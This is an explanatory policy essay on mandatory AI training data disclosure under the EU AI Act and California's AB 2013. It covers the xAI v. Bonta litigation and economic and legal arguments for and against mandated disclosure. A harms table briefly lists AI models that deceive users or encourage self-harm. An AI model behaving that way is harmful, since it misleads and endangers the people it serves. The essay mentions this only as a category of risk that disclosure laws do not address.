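# Mandatory AI Training Data Disclosure and the Risk of Assurance Without Safety

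## What the laws require and how disclosure is meant to reduce harm

Mandatory training data disclosure laws require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to publish a description of the data used to train their models. The European Union has required this since August 2025 under Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act, and California has required it since January 2026 under AB 2013. Under both laws, a company complies by posting a summary on its website and does not have to release the data itself.

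Both laws are examples of mandated disclosure, in which a government requires sellers to give information and relies on other people to use it. Nutrition labels and loan cost statements work the same way. Governments use mandated disclosure instead of, or alongside, substantive rules, which govern what a company may do. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether disclosure reduces harm in this case or mainly gives the impression that someone has dealt with it.

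### Training data and why developers stopped describing it

Training data is the text, images, audio and other material from which an AI model learns. A model begins as a very large network of numerical connections with no useful settings. During training, software feeds it data and keeps adjusting the connections until the network represents the data well. *AB 2013* (2024), an analysis written for legislators by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compares training to digestion. According to the analysis, each piece of data affects every part of the model, so engineers can remove a piece only by training the model again from scratch. This matters for disclosure because both laws set their deadline at the model's release, when the expensive part of training is already over.

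Developers first pre-train a model on the bulk of the data, much of it from the open web. They then post-train it on smaller, more deliberately chosen collections, such as example answers written by people, human ratings of the model's replies, and synthetic data, which other AI models generate. Post-training does much to shape how a model behaves towards its users. The EU duty covers data from every stage of training, but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question. California's definition of training is wider in one respect, because it includes testing and so covers data that developers use only to evaluate a model.

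By 2023 leading developers had stopped describing this material in detail. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024), a later analysis of the same bill, collects their reasons. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 that year, it declined to explain how it had built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The competitive argument has some substance. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing to the Assembly committee for an industry coalition, said that skill in selecting data helps distinguish one developer from another.

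Another, less flattering reason for secrecy is the fear of lawsuits. The Senate committee quoted a 2023 investigation by Schaul and colleagues, which concluded that many companies kept no record of their training data, even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted work that they had taken without consent. It also quoted a *New York Times* report that managers and lawyers at Meta had discussed gathering copyrighted material from across the internet even if lawsuits followed. Unlike the wish to protect trade secrets from rivals, fear of a lawsuit suggests that the details would be useful to somebody with a legitimate claim.

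### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use in California, or substantially modifies one, whether or not users pay. It reaches back to systems released since 1 January 2022. The developer must post its documentation before each release and before each update that materially changes how the system works. The statute, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces in full, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least twelve topics:

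1. their sources or owners
2. how they further the system's intended purpose
3. how many data points they contain, in general ranges if the developer prefers
4. what types of data points they contain
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
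8. whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers, with identities removed)
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Five of these (numbers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12) can be answered with just a yes or no. For a model trained on the open web, the answers on copyright and personal information will almost certainly be yes, which a reader could have guessed without the disclosure.

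Legislators chose this level of generality on purpose. An early draft called for a description of "each dataset", including sample values. The Assembly committee's staff worried that a rival could combine many harmless descriptions and infer exactly what had gone into a model, so they proposed the "high-level summary" instead. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the statute doesn't define the phrase and that the state's Attorney General had issued no guidance by January 2026. The list of topics also opens with "including, but not limited to", which the trade group Chamber of Progress complained left companies unsure what else they had to publish.

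The law's narrow exemptions cover systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft, and defence or national security systems that only a federal body can use. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that small companies and developers who give their models away get no general exemption. The law remains in force while xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenges it in federal court.

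AB 2013 names no enforcing agency and sets no penalty of its own. The Assembly committee expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. Under that law, according to the California Attorney General, a court can order a company to comply and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 17206* (2026), only public lawyers, including the Attorney General and district attorneys, can sue for that penalty. Private litigants can seek an injunction or the return of their money, but the Attorney General says they cannot get damages or civil penalties. An artist who finds a summary missing or empty therefore has little to gain by suing over the summary itself.

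### The EU's public summary

The EU duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements, but they must still publish this summary.

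California lets each developer choose the form of its summary. The EU requires developers to use the three-part template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

The opening part covers who made the model, what languages and kinds of content the data includes, when collection ended, and roughly how much data there was. The size bands are very broad. For text, the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a ten-thousand-fold range.

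The second part lists data sources, and here the detail varies with the kind of source:

- **Public datasets.** Providers name and link each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type (text, images and so on). They describe the rest in general terms.
- **Web pages they collected themselves.** Providers name their crawlers (the programs that copy pages), explain how these treated paywalls and opt-out signals, and list the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
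- **Licensed data.** Providers state only that they have licences from rightsholders and what type of content these cover.
- **Other private datasets.** Providers name these only if their use is already public knowledge, and otherwise describe them generally.
- **User data and synthetic data.** Providers state whether they trained on users' conversations or on data from their other services, and which AI models generated any synthetic data.

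In the last part, on processing, providers describe how they respected copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining, which EU law otherwise permits, and what they did to remove illegal content.

If a large provider's crawlers copied text from one million domains, its domain list would include 100,000 of them, while a small firm with the same crawl would list 1,000. The owner of an unlisted site could not tell from the list whether the model was trained on their pages. The European Commission recommends that providers answer such owners on request, but does not require it. The list also leaves out pages that the provider did not crawl itself. A company that downloads a snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, reports it as a public dataset and need not break it down by domain.

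The Commission says it varies the level of detail to protect trade secrets. It asks least about licensed data because the rightsholders, as parties to the contracts, already know about it. That reasoning holds for copyright, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether a model learned medicine from journals or from advertisements. The template also leaves out the exact mix of sources, so the researcher could not work out the proportions.

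The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may leave gaps in the summary if they explain why they cannot fill them. A provider that trains a model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

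The penalties differ greatly in scale. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. California's maximum is much harder to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations, and AB 2013 contains no rule for counting them. A developer of ten undocumented models would face at most $25,000 if the court counted one violation per model, but up to $2.5 billion for every million Californian users if it counted one per user.

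### What each law is for

AB 2013 has no statement of purpose, as the law firm ECJ notes, so its aims have to come from the legislative record. The bill's author, Assemblymember Irwin, told the Assembly committee that consumer confidence in AI had lagged behind industry adoption. She said that building this confidence had to "start with the foundations", meaning the selection of training data. Consumers could then use the disclosures to decide whether to trust a product, compare it with competitors, or guard against its shortcomings. The Senate committee's staff added aims beyond helping individual buyers, including finding biases and exposing privacy and copyright problems.

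The EU summary, by contrast, is mainly meant to help people with legitimate interests, especially copyright holders, exercise and enforce rights they already have under EU law. The Commission's notice lists copyright first and data protection second. It then covers companies that build products on a model and want to check the diversity of its data, researchers studying risks, and fair competition. The AI Act separately requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. The summary could therefore do its job without making any model safer, for example by helping a publisher win a licence fee or a person get their data deleted, and a fair assessment of it has to count such results.

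California's aim of building confidence raises a problem that the European aim mostly avoids. A product is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to cause serious harm. Assurance is the belief that a product's risks are under control, whether or not they are. A law can raise assurance without improving safety, which gives people false comfort. Suppose a chatbot's maker posts a long document about data that has no bearing on the chatbot's faults. If consumers trust the chatbot more as a result, the law has met its author's stated aim but left those consumers slightly worse off, because they will take less care.

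### The harms at issue

Arguments about training data often run several kinds of harm together. The two laws bear on them very unevenly.

| Harm | What goes wrong | What developers must publish that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | A model learns from works without their owners' permission | EU: large public datasets, top domains, treatment of opt-outs. California: sources, and whether the data includes protected works |
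| Privacy | Personal details enter the data, and the model may repeat them | EU: whether user data went in, and from which services. California: whether the data includes personal information |
| Bias | The data represents some groups or languages badly | EU: languages, and regional or demographic features where practicable. California: general characteristics |
| Illegal content | The data includes, for example, images of child sexual abuse | EU: steps to remove it. California: any cleaning, and its purpose |
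| Dangerous capabilities | A model can help someone to build a weapon or attack a computer network | Nothing specific |
| Harmful behaviour | A model deceives its users or encourages them to hurt themselves | Nothing specific |

Copyright infringement, breaches of privacy and illegal content are problems in the data, so an accurate account of the data is direct evidence of them. For example, the Assembly committee's analysis cites researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory who found 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of images that developers commonly used for training. The researchers could do this because they could search the dataset itself, and neither law provides that access. Dangerous capabilities and harmful behaviour are properties of the finished model, so a description of the data is at best indirect evidence of them. Bias falls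 between the two groups because it often starts in the data but is visible only in the model's output.

MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a court brief supporting AB 2013, in which AI researchers and two policy groups say that secrecy about training data can conceal, among other things, "benchmark contamination". This occurs when test questions leak into the training data, so that a model's scores overstate its ability.

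### From a published fact to less harm

Publishing a summary does nothing to a model. Disclosure reduces harm through a chain of events, and each event depends on those before it. The company publishes a true and relevant fact. Someone finds it, understands it and is in a position to act on it. The company then responds to what that person does, and the response actually lowers the harm. The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of conditional probabilities, each of them the chance of one event given that all the earlier ones have happened:

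P(harm falls through disclosure) = P(fact published) × P(found, given published) × P(understood, given found) × P(able to act, given understood) × P(company responds, given action) × P(harm falls, given response)

Suppose a company has trained a chatbot on private messages from another of its products, and the chatbot sometimes repeats personal details from them. The table uses invented numbers to show the chain for one ordinary user, who might cancel a subscription, and for one regulator or journalist, who might open a case or run a story.

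| Step | One ordinary user | One regulator or journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes the fact | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reader finds it | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Reader understands it | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reader can act on it | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Company responds | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Harm falls | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **All steps together** | **0.0000048 (about 1 in 208,000)** | **0.1134 (about 1 in 9)** |

No single step accounts for the gap. The regulator does better at finding, understanding, acting and getting a response, and the advantages multiply.

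Because a company has many more users than regulators, the users' combined effect also has to be counted. If a company with a million users has published the fact, and 2% of them find it, 30% of those understand it, and 20% of those can act, then 1,200 people can act. The company would respond to a single loss of 0.12% of its customers rather than weigh 1,200 separate complaints. If a loss of that size had a 0.05 probability of changing what the company does, the whole chain would succeed with a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.02. That is far higher than the probability for one user alone, but still less than a fifth of the figure for the single regulator. Having many users helps much more when they act together than when they leave unnoticed.

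Expert readers do not make up for a poor summary, however. If the company wrote so vaguely that the relevant fact had only a 0.1 chance of appearing, the regulator's figure would drop from about 1 in 9 to about 1 in 71. Of the same million users, 20,000 find the summary, and 14,000 of those do not understand it, nearly twelve times as many as those who act. If the document's existence alone reassures those 14,000, the law has produced more misplaced trust than pressure on the company.

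The calculation doesn't account for companies that might clean up their data before publication because they expect people to read the disclosure, even if nobody does. It does show that the intended reader matters as much as the list of required facts. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported AB 2013, raised this with the Assembly committee in 2024. The group wrote that technical disclosures might suit engineers and scientists and allow "some checks and balances". But if the bill was for reasonably tech-savvy members of the public, it argued, legislators would have to prescribe a format, or the documents would be virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer. The legislature kept the consumer as the intended reader but enacted the law without prescribing a format.

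## The case for requiring disclosure

Supporters defend training data disclosure in two ways. Some argue that people cannot protect their interests without knowing the facts, so disclosure has to come first. Others argue that disclosure reduces harm only under certain conditions, and that lawmakers should design the rules to meet them. This second group makes a more modest claim and agrees with much of what critics say.

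### Interests that people cannot see

Novelists who suspect that a developer trained a model on their books can try to prove it by prompting the model to reproduce passages. The *New York Times* cited near-verbatim excerpts of its articles when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, notes in a court brief supporting AB 2013. But Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so novelists who get no passages out still do not know whether the developer used their books.

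Shen and colleagues describe a recent American ruling that let data owners inspect a developer's training data, but only after a lawsuit had begun, and a lawsuit needs grounds. A public account of sources helps earlier, when a publisher is deciding whether there is anything to pursue. It can also help privacy authorities, which can usually demand documents from a company but must first decide which company to investigate.

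The Mozilla Foundation and Open Future, a European think tank, applied this reasoning to the EU summary while the Commission was still preparing its template. In *Sufficiently Detailed?* (2024), they argued that the "legitimate interests" mentioned in the AI Act go beyond copyright and include privacy, scientific research and protection from discrimination. They wanted a template detailed enough to serve all these interests.

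The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that people need information about large technology companies' systems as citizens as well as consumers. According to *xAI v. Bonta*, the institute's summary of the brief it filed in July 2026, these companies control what anyone can learn about their systems. The institute exists to defend free speech, so its support for a law that compels companies to speak carries some weight.

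Business customers may be the most persuasive example of consumers who would use training data disclosures. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology describes a model for reading medical scans that misses disease in younger patients because its developer trained it only on patients over a certain age. A hospital choosing such a model has the expertise to ask about its training data and a strong reason to care. Financial advisers have a similar problem, because a tool trained on confidential market information could put them in breach of securities law.

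Large customers can also protect themselves by contract. According to the same brief, some developers promise to cover their customers' copyright liability, which gives those customers less reason to ask what went into the model. Such a promise would not help the hospital, and neither law guarantees that the hospital would learn the patients' ages.

People who argue for disclosure because it reveals hidden interests have to concede that revealing a problem does not fix it. Shen and colleagues call disclosure necessary but not sufficient for protecting copyright. If American courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, which requires no licence, disclosure will tell novelists that their books were used, but they will have no claim over that use. The argument therefore depends on other laws giving people rights worth enforcing.

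### Why developers do not volunteer the information

Information asymmetry exists when one side of a deal knows something important that the other does not. George Akerlof showed in 1970 how this can ruin a market. Buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer an average price, owners of good cars refuse it, and the average quality of the cars left for sale falls.

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why the market might solve this without a law. Suppose that developers are spread evenly along a scale of training data quality from 0 to 100, and that each can prove its score at no cost. Buyers at first assume that a silent developer scores 50, the average, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then realise that the silent developers all score below 50 and lower their assumption to 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues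 until only the very worst developers have no reason to publish, and buyers treat silence as a sign of bad data.

The reasoning assumes that publishing costs nothing, that buyers can trust what they read, and that they notice silence and think the worst of it. Lawsuits break the first assumption. Boyan Jovanovic added a cost of disclosure to this kind of model in 1982, and a simple version shows the effect. Let c be the legal cost a developer expects from publishing, measured in the same points as quality, and let t be the score below which developers stay silent. Silent developers then average t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

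t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If c is 10, developers scoring below 20 stay silent. If c is 30, those scoring below 60 do. If c is 50 or more, no developer publishes, so buyers learn nothing from a developer's silence.

AI developers before 2025 were somewhere along this range. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score developers' openness, found in 2025 that companies were least transparent about training data and computing power, and also varied most in this area. The model probably understates the problem, because it treats legal cost as unrelated to data quality. Books and professional journalism are valuable training material, but they are also the kind whose owners sue. A developer with an excellent dataset may therefore risk more by describing it than one with a poor dataset.

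A disclosure law changes the calculation by putting a price on silence. If p is the penalty a silent developer expects, the threshold becomes:

t = 2(c − p)

With a legal cost of 30, a penalty of 1 lowers the threshold only from 60 to 58. A penalty of 20 lowers it to 20, and a penalty of 30 makes everyone publish. So the economic case supports a disclosure duty only when the penalty is comparable to the legal cost of being candid. Shen and colleagues doubt that AB 2013's penalty is large enough. They think a developer could rationally ignore the law because disclosure would expose the developer to more serious liability under copyright and privacy law. The EU's fines are much more likely to be large enough. A developer can also avoid the legal cost by publishing something too vague to help a claimant, and unless a regulator objects, it avoids the penalty too.

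### xAI v. Bonta

xAI has attacked this reasoning in court. It sued Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order stopping the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win.

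xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional claims. The first is that California is taking its property without paying for it. The company says that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets, which lose their value once rivals read them. It gives the example of legal data. Many developers copy material from court websites, but one that also uses a less obvious source may get a better model, and a rival could copy that choice as soon as it saw the name.

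The example is plausible, but a footnote to the same motion weakens it. xAI had already posted a "high-level, limited disclosure" that it says revealed no trade secrets. It objects that California might demand more. Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had also posted general summaries, and that if the state accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance requires revealing anything valuable. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a campaign group's guide to the case, objects that xAI is claiming other people's data and copyrighted work as its own secret. This is a fair moral point, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because an unusual combination of public material can be a trade secret.

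xAI's second claim concerns free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and xAI argues that AB 2013 forces it to publish facts it would rather keep to itself. It also objects to the exemptions for security, aircraft and defence systems, and to the legislature's interest in bias, as signs that California favours some viewpoints over others. Its third claim is that the law is too vague to obey. The company says that it cannot know whether a "high-level summary" should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

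xAI also argues that consumers gain nothing from the law. It says people care about how well a model performs, so test results are far more useful to them than a list of datasets, which only competitors have the skill to use. This is largely right about ordinary users, but it leaves out other people who might read a summary. A description detailed enough to help a rival copy a model would also help a researcher looking for contaminated benchmarks or a publisher looking for its own archive.

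Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI an injunction against California's training-transparency law on 4 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning on speech and vagueness. Bernal treated the required summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech, because they tell customers about a product. Before relying on a model for medical questions, a person might reasonably want to know whether its developer had used medical data. On vagueness, Bernal observed that the statute follows "high-level summary" with a precise list, and that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout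 its own complaint.

Judge Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make useful judgements from this information. That is a low bar, and he did not find that the summaries work. Bernal also wrote that further litigation might show that high-level summaries are of limited use for important consumer decisions, and that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim. Supporters of disclosure won at this stage because xAI had the burden of proof.

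xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its opening brief it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Much of the appeal concerns which of three legal tests the judges should apply.

| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
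| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a rule that fits it tightly | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal applied it |
| The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising | The facts are uncontroversial, and the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest without being an undue burden | California and the groups supporting it |

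California replied in July that the law gives people facts to help them choose between models, which it called "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). According to Popular AI, the state's lawyers also said that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. xAI answered in September that competitors could use even an incomplete list of its sources to work out which data to gather.

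The state's defence creates a difficulty for supporters, because a summary that reveals less makes the law safer from the trade secrets claim but also less informative to a publisher or a hospital. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53, another California AI law, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, whereas AB 2013 has no such procedure, so what they must reveal depends entirely on the meaning of "high-level".

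A win for California under the most lenient test would also be weak evidence that disclosure reduces harm, because the state would need to show only a reasonable connection between the duty and its aims. Intermediate scrutiny requires the law to directly advance those aims, so evidence about who reads the summaries could matter at trial.

If the judges apply strict scrutiny on appeal and strike down AB 2013, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. xAI (2026) sees the opposite danger, arguing in a Supreme Court brief in another case that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled speech "has no limiting principle". The Ninth Circuit has recently shown that it will treat parts of a disclosure regime differently. In November 2026, it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations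 and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns temporary relief, so a ruling for xAI would only suspend enforcement against the company while its constitutional claims go to trial.

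### Disclosure that works only under conditions

The best-known version of the conditional argument is in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. They use the term "targeted transparency" for policies in which a government requires the disclosure of specified facts in a standard form so that identified users will act on them.

Fung, Graham and Weil describe how disclosure works as a cycle. Users consider a new fact when making a decision they already make routinely, and some choose differently because of it. The company notices the change, works out the cause and alters its conduct as lawmakers intended. This resembles the chain of probabilities set out earlier, but Fung, Graham and Weil also explain when the steps are likely to succeed. Users respond when a fact reaches them at the time and place of a decision, in a form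 they can take in quickly. Companies respond when they can see what users are doing and have a reason to care.

For example, Los Angeles County inspectors give a restaurant a letter grade for hygiene, and the owner posts it by the entrance. Diners see the grade while choosing where to eat and need no training to read it. An owner with a B can see whether tables are empty and knows what the inspectors want fixed.

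AB 2013 meets few of these conditions for ordinary users. Developers post the summary on their websites in whatever format they like, and people opening a chatbot have no reason to visit that page. Even if some users left because of a dataset, the company would find it hard to tell them from users who left over price.

Organised readers are more likely to meet these conditions. A large publisher may already have staff who look for unlicensed uses of its catalogue, and they could check a standard EU summary as part of that work. If they found something and made a claim, the AI company would certainly notice. Disclosure would then work through the courts or a licence negotiation, without anyone having to switch chatbots.

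Supporters of mandatory disclosure concede that many disclosure laws fail. According to a summary by Shen and colleagues, a book by Fung, Graham and Weil found that public disclosures were frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information was poor or companies found loopholes. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider cite similar failures to argue that lawmakers should abandon mandated disclosure. The two sides disagree largely about whether better design can prevent such failures often enough to make disclosure laws worthwhile.

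### Three gaps in training data laws

Shen and colleagues, a group of ten Stanford researchers, apply this conditional approach to training data. They support transparency but identify three gaps between the laws' stated aims and their likely effects.

The specification gap is the gap between a law's aims and the disclosures it requires. The researchers matched each aim with the least disclosure that would serve it. A general description of the training data is enough for a customer who wants to avoid any product trained on personal data. A writer who wants to know whether a model was trained on their book would need a membership query, which checks whether a given document was in the training data. No current law provides for such queries.

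The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do. Supporters often compare training data summaries to nutrition labels, and Shen and colleagues respond by citing the enforcement record of American food labelling. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. These agencies employ many expert scientists, whereas few government bodies have much expertise in AI.

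To close this gap, the researchers want a law to name one responsible agency, fund it properly and set penalties in proportion to the violation. The EU does well on the agency and the penalties, since the AI Office is in charge and fines rise with turnover. AB 2013 does badly on both, although Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce it. Private litigants would also have difficulty proving their case under AB 2013. Shen and colleagues explain that copyright owners could not rely on the harm of having their work used, and would have to show a financial loss from the developer's failure to disclose that use.

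The impact gap remains even if a law requires the right facts and companies report them truthfully, because readers may not understand the disclosures or may have no alternative product to choose. Developers commonly pre-train on as much of the internet as they can, and Shen and colleagues suggest that every model that writes good news articles may need copyrighted text. A customer who wants to avoid models trained on personal data could therefore have an accurate summary of every product on the market and still find none that qualifies.

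Companies may also respond in ways lawmakers did not intend. When American law began to require sesame on allergen labels, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to face a penalty for reporting too much than too little. Developers could respond to some of California's questions in the same way, answering "yes" on copyright and personal information for every model without examining its data, to avoid the risk of a false denial.

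Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers choose clear aims, standardise the disclosure format and design it for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret complex disclosures for everyone else. This gives up much of the original case for AB 2013, whose author expected consumers to read the summaries and compare products themselves. The researchers also accept that some goals need a different kind of law.

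## The case that mandated disclosure does not work

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not think better design will fix disclosure laws. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), a draft of their 2011 article, they found several hundred disclosure mandates in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, covering businesses from mortgage lenders to dog breeders. They surveyed studies of such laws and concluded that disclosure regularly fails to improve people's decisions. They criticize laws that make companies give standard information to non-experts, who are supposed to choose better as a result. They accept that information is sometimes useful.

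They argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers, companies and readers each get several difficult things right. In a largely sympathetic reply, *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, Craswell (2013) counts nine steps, from lawmakers identifying a real problem to readers working out what a fact means for their own choice. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all nine would succeed only about 13% of the time.

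### Why lawmakers keep choosing disclosure

Disclosure appeals to supporters of free markets because it leaves prices and products alone, and to people who value autonomy because it leaves the decision with the individual. It also costs the government almost nothing. According to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, companies rarely fight it hard because they prefer it to stricter rules. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires American lenders to state the cost of credit in a standard way, passed the Senate by 92 votes to 0.

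When mandated disclosure fails, lawmakers seldom blame the method, because they can always conclude that the disclosure needed more detail. American home buyers already received many mandatory disclosures before the mortgage crisis of 2008, and reformers responded partly by requiring more.

AB 2013 only partly fits this account. It cost the state little, since it names no enforcing agency, and it does not restrict what developers train on. But business groups objected to the bill, and xAI is still fighting the law in court, which suggests that companies see it as more than a harmless formality.

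### Too much to read

Ben-Shahar and Schneider call their main objection the quantity problem. A disclosure detailed enough to support a good decision is usually too long to use, and one short enough to use leaves out things that matter. Their example is the Miranda warning, in which American police tell suspects their rights. These warnings average 96 words, but one researcher estimated that a suspect can take in fewer than 75.

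Asking people what they want to know does not help, because they ask for nearly everything. In one large study, 76% of patients wanted to hear about any side effect of a treatment, however rare. Consumers who received a Minnesota institute's 16-page comparison of 38 health plans on 20 measures, potentially 760 results, found it cumbersome.

Shortening each document would not solve the accumulation problem, because every disclosure would still compete with all the others for attention. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of the pair's book of the same name, describes a much clearer mortgage form that an American consumer agency designed and that did well in laboratory tests. Real borrowers receive it in a stack of at least 50 forms, so a borrower who spent an hour on the stack would have at most 72 seconds for each. Ben-Shahar compares attention to common land that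 lawmakers overgraze, because each new mandate takes a little attention from the rest and no single agency can reduce the total amount of disclosure.

The book also argues that most people do not want to make these decisions. *TMI?*, a review of the book (Bubb, 2015), reports some of its evidence. In one study, half of patients wanted their doctor to choose their treatment. In another, employees typically spent less than an hour deciding how to invest their pensions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider consider this sensible, since studying every disclosure would leave little time for anything else.

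### Who writes the disclosure

Lawmakers can specify exactly what a company must disclose, or set a general standard and let the company interpret it. Specific requirements depend on lawmakers knowing in advance which facts will matter, while a general standard gives companies little guidance and a lot of freedom.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe companies leaving important information out of mandated disclosures. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might lead to worse treatment. More often they presented the incentives as rewards for better care. European law required leaflets in medicine packets to list side effects in terms patients could understand, but a later study found that 40% of leaflets didn't indicate how likely any side effect was. Companies risk little by leaving such information out, because an omission seldom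 hurts any one person enough to justify a lawsuit.

Complex rules, as well as bad faith, can make mandated disclosure fail. American credit disclosure rules became so complicated that even the Federal Reserve's own compliance pamphlets violated them.

California's requirement for a "high-level summary" has the weaknesses of a general standard, although its list of twelve topics limits what a developer can leave out. The EU template leaves developers less discretion, but companies still describe their data cleaning in their own words and have a strong incentive to describe it favorably.

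### How disclosure can displace stronger rules

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure does harm, mainly by taking the place of better protection. Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure mandate may "regard their mission accomplished" and avoid the harder, more controversial work of regulating conduct.

Disclosure can also weaken existing protections. American courts can strike down a grossly unfair contract term, but often only if the company hid it. A company that gave the customer the required form can argue that it hid nothing, even if the customer never read the form.

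People who disagree about regulation in general agree that disclosure can let lawmakers avoid regulating. A reviewer in The Regulatory Review accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of trusting markets too much, and thinks the underlying problem is that American law lets companies impose unfair terms at all. The same reviewer still calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating" and says it gives consumers false comfort while legislators move on. Craswell also accepts that disclosure can give lawmakers an excuse to avoid difficult choices.

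The argument that disclosure displaces stronger rules is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can observe the law that a legislature would have passed instead. There are also counterexamples. In the 1980s the US Federal Trade Commission considered making lenders disclose how they collected debts, decided that this would not work, and banned the worst practices. The American government has required fuel economy labels on cars while setting minimum standards for fuel economy. The EU's AI Act requires a training data summary and also makes providers of the most advanced models assess and reduce serious risks. California passed SB 53 a year after AB 2013, so its legislators had not lost interest in AI, but SB 53 also relies heavily on publication. Displacement is therefore a more serious worry in California than in the EU.

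### What they would do instead

Ben-Shahar and Schneider decline to offer a single replacement for mandated disclosure because disclosure laws address too many different problems for one method to solve. In their book, they compare it to bloodletting, which doctors were right to abandon even before they could cure the diseases they had treated with it. In a later essay for The Regulatory Review, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, they say that a method that does not work does not necessarily need a replacement.

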